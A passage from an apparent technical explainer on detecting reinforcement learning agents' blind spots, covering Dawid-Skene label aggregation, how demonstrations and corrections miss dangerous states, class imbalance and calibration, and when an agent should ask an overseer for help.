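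A hypothetical calculation shows why the model divides the states there. Suppose half of the states never get a bad label, 30% are safe but get bad labels three times in ten, and 20% are blind spots that get them six times in ten. A model with two classes must merge two of these groups, which lowers the log-likelihood because the labels become less probable under the simplified model. Merging the blind spots with the mixed safe states loses about 0.022 per label, while merging the two safe groups loses about 0.098. The wrong split, which puts blind spots and safe states in the same class, therefore loses less than a quarter as much, and with many labels per state the method will produce that split.

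The problem goes away when the demonstrator picks any acceptable action, because the agent and the demonstrator then sometimes differ on the left of the screen as well. The safe states become more alike, while the blind spots have a much higher share of bad labels, so the line between the two classes falls in the right place. This takes plenty of data. With few labels, such a demonstrator gave lower accuracy, because the shares of bad labels in safe states and blind spots were still hard to tell apart.

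The agent's own training matters for the same reason. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues cut the agent's training short and kept the perfect demonstrator, accuracy was 0.388. The agent made small, harmless mistakes all over the game, so many safe states never received an acceptable label, and the method separated the states that had only disagreements from all the others. When the agent and the demonstrator were both imperfect, accuracy was 0.944.

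Good sorting did not guarantee a good estimate of the prevalence of blind spots. With the merely acceptable demonstrator, the method underestimated the prevalence, and because the cut-off for asking for help depended on that estimate, the agent asked too seldom. To correct this, the researchers used a third of the labels for perfect demonstrations, estimated the prevalence from those, and did the sorting with the rest. This helped because perfect demonstrations cause many safe states to be labelled as blind spots, which makes the estimate higher and therefore more cautious, though not accurate.

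More data can't fix a model whose assumptions are wrong. *AGORA* (2026), a study of how to combine ratings from AI judges, proves a version of this for Dawid-Skene when item quality varies continuously but the method sorts items into classes. The estimates then converge on the classes that best reproduce the ratings, which may not be the ones that best separate good items from bad, so some of the loss remains however many ratings are collected. The same reasoning applies to Catcher, where the problem was three groups rather than a continuum. The only protection is outside information, such as a few states whose true status is known or a reason to expect safe states to produce similar labels.

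### Methods for rare classes

A majority vote can be the best way to combine labels even when one class is rare. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which a vote matches the best possible method, one that knows the true error rates and the true prevalence. If every labeller errs at the same rate in both directions, and that rate is below one half, the vote is optimal if and only if the rarer class's share of the items exceeds the error rate. For example, the vote is optimal when the error rate is 5% and the rarer class makes up 10% of the items. When error rates differ between the classes, the condition is more complicated, but it still assumes that labels are right more than half the time on each class, which isn't true for a typical blind spot.

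Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, reach a similar conclusion for large crowds whose members differ in skill. They also propose a replacement for Dawid-Skene, called CC-Rasch. Dawid-Skene can allow for labellers who are good at recognising common items and bad at recognising rare ones, but it treats all the items in a class as equally hard. CC-Rasch sets the probability that a labeller recognises an item correctly to

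σ(ability − difficulty), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

and lets both ability and difficulty depend on the item's true class. In the driving example, a blind spot would count as "difficult" if the ambulance seldom turned up. This would relax the assumption that every blind spot has the same q, though Singer and colleagues tested the model on labels for images and text, not on reinforcement learning agents.

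On 16 data sets with two classes, the majority vote recovered an average of 73.2% of rare-class items, compared with 81.1% for Dawid-Skene and 85.9% for CC-Rasch. PLAT, an older method designed for unequal classes, also reached 85.9%. On the four sets where one class was at least three times as common as the other, Dawid-Skene recovered 80.3% and CC-Rasch 88.8%.

In a set of product comparisons, CC-Rasch recovered 82.5% of the rare items, compared with 64.0% for Dawid-Skene, but it also raised more false alarms, and F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.707 instead of 0.843. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm missed rare items and false alarms each do. It probably is for an agent that loses 1,000 when it makes a mistake and 1 when it asks a question.

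Two of the results suggest that better statistics may not solve the problem. On the two data sets with fewer than five labels per item, Dawid-Skene did no better than the vote (68.1% against 68.6%). An agent may well have that few labels for most of its states. In a collection of weather messages with about 20 labels each, where the most common class was ten times the size of the rarest, the vote recovered 11.1% of the rarest class, and neither Dawid-Skene nor CC-Rasch recovered more than 22.2%.

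### When the labellers change or copy each other

Dawid-Skene assumes that error rates are constant, but people who look for something rare get used to answering "no" and miss more of it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and larger crowds missed more than individuals did. A person watching a nearly perfect car might also start to miss its mistakes. If the car's action in a blind spot is wrong one time in ten and the watcher notices only half of the mistakes, 5% of the labels will be "bad" instead of 10%, and the blind spot will look even more like a safe state.

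Changing the feedback labellers receive can reduce this bias. In a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, 20% of the pictures to be labelled showed cancerous cells, and the researchers mixed in other pictures with known answers to give the labellers feedback. Raising the share of feedback pictures that showed cancerous cells from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

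Asking for probabilities also helped. When the feedback matched the true 20%, crowds of nine who gave yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Crowds who gave probabilities missed only about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, after the researchers used the known answers to correct each person's probabilities and then the crowd's average. Correcting only the individuals' probabilities left the crowd missing more than half of the cancerous cells. All this requires cases with known answers, which Dawid-Skene was meant to do without. For someone supervising a car, the equivalent would be staged incidents.

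The method also assumes that the labels for a state are independent of one another, given the state's true status. This is often false for language models that learned from similar data. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case in which each judge is right more often than not, yet any method that assumes independence makes a fixed share of errors however many judges there are. Sometimes the judges all lean towards the wrong label, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A method that models the dependence can distinguish this false agreement from genuine agreement, and its error rate falls towards zero as judges are added.

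The driving example has the same weakness. Suppose one ambulance stays beside the car long enough to produce three bad labels. With the error rates used above, Dawid-Skene multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 5 for each label, or 125 in total, although the car has met only one ambulance and a factor of 5 would be about right. This overstates the risk, which is the safer direction for an error. But if a single white van in a traffic jam produces fifty acceptable labels, Dawid-Skene divides the odds by about 70 after one harmless encounter, which understates the risk.

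## How the choice of situations to label hides failures

A state collects labels only when somebody visits it. It can therefore have no "unacceptable" labels either because it is safe or because nobody was there when things went wrong. Suppose an oracle gives N labels in total, a share d of them falls on one particular state, and the agent's action is wrong in a share q of those cases. The expected number of bad labels for that state is

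N × d × q.

With 50,000 labels, d = 1/1,000 and q = 0.1, the expected number of bad labels is five, and the chance of getting none is below 1%. If whoever chooses the situations reaches that state a hundred times less often, the expected number drops to 0.05 and the chance of getting none rises to 95%, although the state is just as dangerous. Dawid-Skene can't correct for this because it estimates error rates only from the labels that exist.

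### Random states, demonstrations and corrections

In 2018 Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the situations.

With random states, a program draws situations uniformly, so each dangerous situation is as likely to be drawn as any other. The oracle either judges the agent's action or gives the action it would take, for comparison.

With demonstrations, the oracle performs the task from start to finish. In raw demonstrations, every mismatch between the oracle's action and the agent's choice counts as a bad label, while in reviewed demonstrations only those the oracle confirms count.

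With corrections, the agent performs the task while the oracle watches. If the agent chooses an unacceptable action, the oracle stops it and supplies a different one, and the agent continues from there. An action is labeled unacceptable if the oracle interrupts it and acceptable otherwise.

### What a skilled player never shows

In Catcher, the worst place is directly under a bad fruit. A skilled demonstrator moves away from bad fruit, so demonstrations cover states near good fruit and states far from bad fruit, but never states near bad fruit.

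This is worse than a gap in the data, because the most dangerous state in the game can collect plenty of labels, all of them acceptable. The agent's state is the same under a good fruit as under a bad one, and when the demonstrator is skilled enough that all the labels come from good fruit, the observed q is zero.

Corrections come from closer to the danger, because the agent is the one playing and it heads for the fruit. But the overseer steers it away before it gets underneath, so the situations labeled bad are around the edge of the danger zone, with none in the middle. If the agent later starts a game near the middle, it hasn't learned to ask for help there.

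If the overseer steps in at the agent's first departure from the best action, the agent visits much the same states as a demonstrator. The overseer learns more about where the agent would go wrong by letting it go further before correcting it.

### The scores

Ramakrishnan and colleagues again scored the results by F1. With P (precision) for the share of flagged states that are blind spots and R (recall) for the share of blind spots that the method flags, the formula is

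F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If a method is right every time it flags a state (precision 1) but finds only one blind spot in ten (recall 0.1), its F1 is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

The table gives the scores in Catcher. "Seen" states appeared in the feedback, and "unseen" states required the model to generalise.

| Source of labels | Strict oracle, seen | Strict oracle, unseen | Lenient oracle, seen | Lenient oracle, unseen |
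|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
| Raw demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |

With a strict oracle, corrections and demonstrations score about the same, as expected if they visit the same states. With a lenient oracle, corrections do much better. The "seen" states differ from row to row, so the methods were not all tested on the same states, but the gaps are probably too large for this to explain the whole pattern.

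### Why cleaner labels scored worst

The oracle-checked demonstrations had the lowest score in the table, 0.084, which means that precision or recall was no higher than 8.4%. Yet the oracle's review did remove bad labels from safe states, as intended.

The demonstrator had never gone near bad fruit, so most of the mismatches came from harmless states far away from it. Once the oracle had cleared those, hardly any bad labels were left. The method therefore estimated that blind spots were very rare, and it set its cut-off for flagging a state to match that estimate.

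The raw demonstrations had worked partly by accident. When a bad fruit was far away, the demonstrator moved away where the agent would have approached, so the agent recorded a fault and later asked for help in that state. The oracle told it to move away, and it never reached the danger zone. After the review, the agent no longer asked for help at that point, so it moved towards the fruit and reached states where it had no warning.

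The oracle's standard of acceptability contributed to this, because the long-run values behind it are calculated as if play were perfect from the next step onwards. A step towards a distant bad fruit lowers the long-run value only slightly if a perfect player moves next, but in practice the agent moves next and takes another step towards the fruit.

The results in Flappy Bird show how much harm this can do. With a lenient oracle, an agent that never asked for help earned an average reward of −316. One that learned from reviewed demonstrations asked 5% of the time and earned −373, worse than having no blind-spot model. One that learned from raw demonstrations asked 23% of the time and earned −186, and one that learned from corrections asked 14% of the time and earned −125. An agent that always asked earned about 13.

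A higher F1 doesn't guarantee a safer agent either. In Catcher with a lenient oracle, raw demonstrations led to more reward than corrections, even though their F1 was only a third as high, because the agent asked for help more often and so avoided mistakes.

This is a reason to collect labels from situations the existing labels miss, not to prefer wrong labels. In the 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added corrections to a fixed set of 250 demonstration labels in Catcher, and both F1 on seen states and the agent's reward improved considerably.

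### Passing labels on to states nobody visited

Corrections still leave a gap in the labels from the middle of the danger zone. To find out how much this mattered, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent continue into the danger zone after its mistakes and recorded the "bad" labels there. The resulting model performed much better than one based on ordinary corrections. Doing this with a real car would be unsafe, so the run served only as a comparison.

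Their remedy replaces the dangerous visits with predictions:

1. Collect corrections in the usual way.
2. Use the same data to estimate a transition model, T(z, a, z′), which gives the probability that action a in state z leads to state z′.
3. Wherever the oracle interrupted, predict where the agent would have gone next, and attach an "unacceptable" label to each of the next few states.

Suppose the overseer stops the paddle three steps from a bad fruit. The model predicts that the paddle would have been two steps away, then one, then directly underneath, and all of those states get bad labels even though the paddle never reached them.

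In Catcher, this brought performance close to that of the unsafe comparison run. In Flappy Bird, ordinary corrections already worked much better than never asking, and the predicted labels brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks.

Some of the predicted states may actually be safe, so the agent may ask too often. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a little of this for the sake of caution. More seriously, the method can only extend warnings that someone has already given, so it cannot help with ambulances if the overseer never interrupts near one. The transition model also has to be right about places the agent has hardly been. That is easy for a paddle that moves the same way everywhere, but the researchers expect it to be harder when a state has many features.

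How far ahead to carry a label is a real trade-off, and Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, analyse it. Their method changes the agent's policy instead of mapping its blind spots, but the idea is similar. When a person takes over, the method assumes that they would prefer their action to the agent's in each of the next L predicted states as well. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, the agent falls short of the human by an amount of order

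√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist,

where ε is the error left over from training, δ_pref measures how wrong the carried-forward labels are, and δ_dist measures how far the labelled states differ from those the agent visits. A larger L reduces δ_dist because it covers more of the risky states, but it increases δ_pref because the correction goes out of date.

The best L in a driving simulator was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. With a trained program in the human's place, the agent completed 81% of its test drives, compared with 42% when Cai and colleagues removed the carried-forward labels. With a real person supervising, it completed 76%, compared with 46% for the best rival method. This is good evidence that carrying labels forward helps, at least over a fraction of a second. But all the experiments took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the person's correction is right.

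### What real takeovers record

The overseer in Catcher was a program that stepped in exactly when an action became unacceptable, but people are less precise. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 cases in which a driver assistance system switched off and the person kept driving. These systems steer and control speed while a person supervises. They aren't necessarily reinforcement learning agents, but anyone using takeovers as labels would face the same difficulties.

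About 41% of the takeovers were for turns or lane changes, which mostly reflect where the driver wanted to go. Another 19% were for red lights, stop signs or similar. Continuing might well have been wrong there, but such a system may not be built to stop at a red light, so we learn nothing new from the takeover. Sorting the cases is also error-prone. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time.

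The takeovers that do involve danger have the same limitation as the corrections in Catcher. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, and measured time to collision, which is the distance between the vehicles divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. So the car usually came closest to a collision while the human was driving, and the recording can't show what the system would have done had it stayed on.

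People also don't necessarily intervene at the moment of the mistake. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's actions just before an intervention were hardly worse than at other times. The difference was that progress had stalled over the preceding steps. The people's corrections were often poor, and worse than their own demonstrations of the task.

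If drivers behave like this, corrections would work poorly for a car that drives smoothly past an ambulance, because nothing seems to have stalled. This is a guess based on a small study of robot arms, where mistakes do little harm, and a driver who hears a siren may react quite differently. But even a one-second delay would corrupt the labels. An agent that makes ten decisions a second would record ten "acceptable" labels for the actions that caused the problem, then one "unacceptable" label for whatever it did next. The excellent results with simulated overseers therefore probably overstate how well real ones would do.

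### Substitutes for random states

Random states gave by far the best scores, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that they are "not realistic". Drawing states uniformly requires a list of them and a way to put the world into any of them. This is possible in a game, but nobody can place a real car in front of a speeding ambulance as a test. Picking moments at random from ordinary journeys is feasible but much less effective, because ambulances would appear as rarely as they do on the road.

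One substitute is to replay takeovers in simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what the car's software would have done from that moment if the operator had not intervened. If the simulated car's path crossed that of another road user, a model of human reactions estimated whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

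The cars had 20 actual contacts, and the replays added 27 more. Counting only real collisions would have missed more than half of the contacts and five of the eight most severe events. Counting every takeover as a failure would have produced a much larger error, because more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the replay. The replays depend on Waymo's own models, which allow each road user only one response, and Schwall and colleagues call them "informative, but not definitive".

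A replay also has to include whatever made the original situation dangerous. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that generate video of what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had acted differently. The usual method gives the programs only the footage from before the change of action. If a red car pulled out of a side street after that point, the footage doesn't show it, and the program can generate a plausible video without it. In the ambulance example, such an omission could get a dangerous situation labeled "acceptable". Giving the programs the later footage as well recovered much of what they had left out.

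Testers can also start from situations known to be dangerous. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) puts an automated car into simulated scenes based on crashes. This reaches dangerous states quickly, but if the crashes involved human drivers, the scenes reflect human errors, which rarely include mistaking an ambulance for a van. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) instead surrounds the car with simulated traffic, some of it deliberately hostile, to provoke failures that nobody has thought of. This can uncover unexpected combinations of things already in the simulator, but it will not show that the car mistakes ambulances for vans unless somebody has included an ambulance.

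## Training a classifier when dangerous states are rare

Labels cover only visited states, and an agent at work keeps reaching new ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train a classifier, a program that takes a state's features and scores how likely the state is to be a blind spot. This can only work if blind spots have something in common that the agent can perceive, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues explicitly assume that blind spots aren't scattered at random. For example, a car that can't detect sirens might still learn that its mistakes tend to happen beside large white vehicles.

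### The accuracy trap

Suppose an agent has 10,000 states, of which 100 are blind spots. A classifier that labels every state safe is 99% accurate. Another classifier finds 80 of the blind spots but also mislabels 200 safe states as blind spots. It makes 220 mistakes, so it is only 97.8% accurate. Choosing between the two by accuracy would favor the first, even though it finds no blind spots.

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recall a mammography dataset on which a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always predicting the more common class scored 97.68%.

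Training can also produce a classifier that flags nothing, because a classifier that minimises its total number of mistakes gives every group of similar states the label that fits most of them. If 30% of the states in a group are blind spots, calling them all safe produces 30 mistakes per 100 states, and calling them all dangerous produces 70. When blind spots are rare, they may not be the majority in any group, in which case the classifier labels every state safe.

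A classifier that labels every state safe may still have learned something useful, such as that the risk in one group of states is 30 times the average. It labels those states safe because their predicted probability of danger is still below one half, a cut-off that treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. A lower cut-off would solve this if the probabilities were right, but a classifier that has seen few dangerous examples often gets them wrong.

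### Why few examples give low probabilities

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, showed that logistic regression, one of the most common methods for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can sharply underestimate the probability of a rare event. They studied war using data on pairs of countries since the Second World War, in which only 1,042 of 303,814 observations (0.34%) were of countries at war with each other.

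With a single feature x, logistic regression estimates the probability of the event as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x)),

where the data determine β₀ and β₁. Suppose that x is the size of a vehicle and that larger vehicles are more often dangerous. Thousands of safe examples show almost exactly how large a harmless vehicle can be. But if there are only five dangerous examples, the smallest of them is probably larger than the smallest dangerous vehicle on the road. The boundary between safe and dangerous therefore ends up too far towards the large vehicles, and the method gives too low a probability of danger.

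For a simplified case in which β₁ is known to be 1, King and Zeng derive the approximate error in β₀:

(p̄ − 0.5) / (n p̄ (1 − p̄)),

where n is the number of observations and p̄ the average probability of the event. When events are rare, this is close to −1/(2 × the number of events). Five events make the estimated odds about 10% too low, and 50 events make them about 1% too low.

The usual calculation also treats the estimated coefficients as exact, which lowers the estimated probability further. Suppose the best estimate for a state is 1%, but the log-odds could just as easily be one unit higher or lower. The probability would then be 2.7% or 0.4%, which averages to 1.5%. King and Zeng recommend averaging over the uncertainty like this. In simulations with 1,000 observations and events in 1.1% of them, their corrected probabilities differed from the usual ones by up to about three percentage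 points. With 20,000 observations and events in 0.15% of them, the difference was still up to 1.8 points.

Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, objects that the problem is a small number of events, not a low event rate. At the same rate of 2%, 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, but 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty. King and Zeng's own formula supports this, since the error depends almost entirely on the number of events. Their sample of 20,000 contained only about 30 events. Adding 10,000 labels from safe states will therefore do little to improve the classifier, while adding 50 known blind spots could improve it a lot.

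### Balancing the data and undoing it

The usual remedy for class imbalance is to make the rare class count for more during training. With 1% blind spots, there are several ways to do this:

- Class weights multiply the penalty for a mistake on a blind spot by 99.
- Oversampling repeats the blind spots until there are as many of them as there are safe states.
- Undersampling discards safe states until the two classes are equal.
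- SMOTE, a form of oversampling, invents new examples. It picks a rare example xᵢ and one of its nearest rare neighbours xⱼ, and adds the point xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

After balancing, a classifier can no longer do well by calling everything safe. But its scores now describe a world in which half of all states are blind spots. If α is the true prevalence, α′ the prevalence in the training data and s the score, the probability in the real world is

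p = s(α/α′) / [s(α/α′) + (1 − s)(1 − α)/(1 − α′)].

Going from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 99, and the formula divides them by 99 again.

| Score after balancing | True probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 |

So a score of 0.9 means a probability of only about one in twelve. In logistic regression, the same correction subtracts a constant from the intercept β₀, here ln 99, or about 4.6.

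The table also shows that a cut-off of 0.5 on the balanced scores flags the same states as a cut-off of 0.01 on true probabilities. If a classifier already gives good probabilities, a developer can therefore lower the cut-off instead of balancing the data.

Balancing the data can also make a classifier's test results misleading. If a developer copies the rare examples before setting aside test data, copies of the same example can end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates the classifier's score. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole data set before splitting it. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies on predicting premature births, in which the studies' near-perfect scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before resampling.

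### Is balancing worth it?

Recent evidence suggests that balancing often damages calibration with little benefit. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained medical risk models with and without balancing on ten data sets covering more than 600,000 patients. They measured each model's AUC, the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. Balancing changed AUC by 0.01 or less at the median and never improved it systematically, but it made the predicted probabilities clearly less accurate.

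In one of the data sets, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. A model trained on the original data had an average squared error of 0.027. After oversampling, the error was 0.162, although the AUC was still 0.83. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have given an error of only 0.038.

Most of this miscalibration is predictable. Raising the share of positive cases from 4% to 50% should multiply the predicted odds by 24. Andersen and colleagues report a calibration intercept of −3.27 for the oversampled model, which means its odds were about 26 times too high. Dividing them by 24, as in the formula above, would have removed nearly all of that error. With SMOTE, the same model's odds were only about six times too high, so the same correction would have made them about four times too low.

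In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the formula on models trained with SMOTE and found that it didn't help. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu argues that SMOTE changes both the number of rare examples and what they look like, and the formula can correct only for the number. There was also little to correct, since the same type of model had a gap of 0.082 without SMOTE.

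Recalibration, which uses held-out cases with known outcomes to learn how scores translate into probabilities, did help. It reduced the gap to 0.026. Averaged over both types of model in the study, recalibrated SMOTE models were better calibrated than models with no balancing. This is the best reply to the critics, but Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration could not fully repair the damage.

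Liu also found that class weights raised the average gap only from 0.052 to 0.058, compared with 0.186 for undersampling. This may hold only for the tree-based models in the study. In logistic regression, giving an example a weight of 99 produces the same fit as including it 99 times.

Undersampling did worst on a data set where the common class was 70 times the size of the rare one, with a gap of 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 examples, because another random sample of that size gave almost the same result. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone could easily account for the gap. A classifier trained on balanced data that hadn't learned to tell the classes apart would give every case a score of about 0.5, when the rare class's true share was 0.014.

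Balancing the training data does improve predictions for some classifiers. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets, in which SMOTE gave better results than no oversampling on every measure with all four types of classifier. For decision trees, it raised the AUC from 0.812 to 0.881. But the benchmark did not include the strongest classifiers or a test of moving the cut-off alone. In Intharah and colleagues' own tests with random forests and gradient boosting, SMOTE did not improve the AUC, and tuning the cut-off without resampling gave a better balance between catching rare cases and passing common ones.

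van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, had reached a similar conclusion for logistic regression. Balancing made the models overestimate risk, and its improvement in the balance between missed cases and false alarms was no greater than that from shifting the cut-off.

The case for balancing is therefore weak when a developer has a strong classifier and needs accurate probabilities. It is stronger when the classifier is weak or only the ranking matters. All this evidence comes from ordinary tabular data, not from agents' states.

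### How the blind-spot model decides when to ask

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use oversampling, but they don't assume the resulting scores are accurate. They start from the output of the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates a label for each visited state and a confidence in that label.

1. Search for good settings for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The researchers try settings at random, test each by three-fold cross-validation on oversampled data, and keep those with the best average F1.
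2. Set aside 30% of the labelled states for calibration.
3. Oversample the blind spots in the remaining 70% until the classes are equal, and train the forest, giving more weight to states with more confident labels.
4. Score the states that were set aside, and choose the cut-off so that the share above it equals the prevalence estimated by Dawid-Skene.

Suppose the calibration set has 300 states and the estimated prevalence is 10%. The cut-off then goes just below the 30th highest score. During the task, the agent asks the oracle what to do whenever a state scores above the cut-off, and otherwise follows its own policy.

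This avoids the damage from oversampling, because inflating all the scores doesn't change which 30 are highest. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the step calibration, but it only makes the total number of alarms match the estimated number of blind spots. A score of 0.9 still doesn't mean a 90% probability that the state is a blind spot.

Setting the cut-off from the estimated prevalence also makes the agent's safety depend on that estimate. Suppose 30 of 300 states (10%) are blind spots, but the estimate is 4%. The cut-off then falls just below the 12th highest score, so even a classifier that ranked every state perfectly would find only 12 of the 30 blind spots. In general, the share of blind spots it can find is at most the estimated prevalence divided by the true prevalence.

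### What happened when the agent could ask

The table gives the average rewards in the altered version of Flappy Bird.

| Source of labels | Strict oracle: reward | Strict oracle: asked | Lenient oracle: reward | Lenient oracle: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Raw demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
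| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| None, always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |

The model trained on corrections from a lenient oracle performed best among the learned models. Its agent asked 14% of the time and made up 58% of the difference in score between never asking and always asking. This is good evidence that the model can direct questions to where they matter. But the agent still scored 138 points less than one that always asked, a larger loss than the 100-point penalty for a dangerous approach to a copper pipe.

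The reviewed demonstrations helped when the oracle was strict and did harm when it was lenient. The lenient oracle had labelled the early part of the flight safe, so the agent didn't ask for help there. It flew high, although a good player flies low in that part. That explains why it did no better than an agent that never asked, but not why it did worse. The occasional help may have kept the bird in the air longer, so that it met more copper pipes, but this is a guess.

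### Better labels, lower reward

In the game Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared a perfect demonstrator with an acceptable one. The acceptable demonstrator gave Dawid-Skene much better data for classifying states, but the agent that learned from it earned far less reward.

| Demonstrator | Accuracy of sorting | F1, seen states | AUC | Asked | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.60 | 28.8% | 44.9 |
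| Merely acceptable | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.96 | 15.4% | −9.7 |

The agent that identified its blind spots with an excellent AUC of 0.96 performed worse than the one with an AUC of 0.60, which is only a little better than guessing.

This happened because Dawid-Skene underestimated the prevalence with the merely acceptable demonstrator, so the procedure set the cut-off too high. As a result, the agent did not ask for help in many states that its classifier had correctly ranked as dangerous. With the perfect demonstrator, the agent asked nearly twice as often, many times needlessly, and so received enough help to stay safe.

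More labels from the merely acceptable demonstrator lowered the agent's reward, because Dawid-Skene produced more confident answers while still underestimating the prevalence.

To check this explanation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave both models the true prevalence. The better labels then led to a much higher reward than the worse ones, which is strong evidence that the cut-off had caused the problem, not the labels or the classifier. In practice, nobody knows the true prevalence, so the researchers estimated it from a separate batch of perfect demonstrations.

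That patch improves the reward, but even an exact estimate of the prevalence is a poor guide to when an agent should ask, because it ignores how much harm a mistake would do. A cut-off that takes this harm into account would be better, but it requires calibrated probabilities, and calibrating them requires a set of states whose true status is known. If 1% of states are blind spots, 1,000 states chosen at random will contain only about ten of them. Labels from Dawid-Skene are no substitute for known ones, because recalibrating on them would carry their errors into the probabilities.

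### The price of an alarm

The rewards above don't include a penalty for asking, so an agent that always asks looks best. Suppose that asking at every step of a Flappy Bird episode carries a total penalty of K points, that the penalty is proportional to the number of questions, and that episodes are about equally long. With a lenient oracle, always asking earns 12.7 − K, while the model trained on corrections earns −125 − 0.14K. The model earns more than always asking once K exceeds about 160. Above about 1,360, the penalty for even the model's few questions outweighs their benefit, and the agent would do better never to ask. With 100 decisions in an episode, the model is therefore the best of the three options if the penalty per question is between about 1.6 and 13.6 points.

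False alarms outnumber real ones very easily when danger is rare. If a classifier flags a share h of the blind spots and a share f of the safe states, the share of its alarms that are correct is

αh / [αh + (1 − α)f].

Suppose a good classifier catches 90% of blind spots and wrongly flags 5% of safe states. If 1% of all states are blind spots, only 15% of the states it flags are blind spots. If 0.1% of all states are blind spots, that share falls below 2%. Suppose also that the agent's action is wrong only one time in ten in a blind spot, and that the agent visits all states equally often. Then, even when 1% of states are blind spots, an overseer asked about flagged states will find a real problem in about one question out of 65.

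Those 64 needless questions can still be worthwhile. With the penalties used earlier, asking 65 questions incurs a total penalty of 65 and prevents a loss of 1,000. But this assumes that the overseer answers every question correctly, as the oracle program did in these experiments. People would probably miss some of the real problems, which would be even rarer here than the cancerous cells that the students so often overlooked.

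A more cautious cut-off could therefore make the agent less safe. Suppose it raises the share of dangerous moments at which the agent asks for help from 90% to 95%, but the extra false alarms reduce the share of those moments that the overseer recognises as dangerous from 80% to 70%. The agent and overseer together would then prevent 66.5% of the mistakes instead of 72%. These figures are invented, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues have yet to test their method with human overseers. Anyone setting the cut-off for a real car would need to measure both how often it asks and how well people respond.

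## Which measures of uncertainty reveal rare failures

A blind-spot classifier needs an oracle to label its examples. Many methods try to do without one by measuring how uncertain the agent's own model is, so that the agent can ask for help, slow down or stop when the uncertainty is high. This works only if the uncertainty rises where the agent is likely to fail, which it doesn't for some rare failures.

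### Lack of data and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. A car that has never driven on ice can't predict its braking distance there, but practice on ice would fix that. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, so no amount of driving will let a car predict whether the lorry ahead is about to throw up a stone.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set out the usual way to separate the two. Take a collection of models that all fit the training data, and measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. Then

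H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + disagreement.

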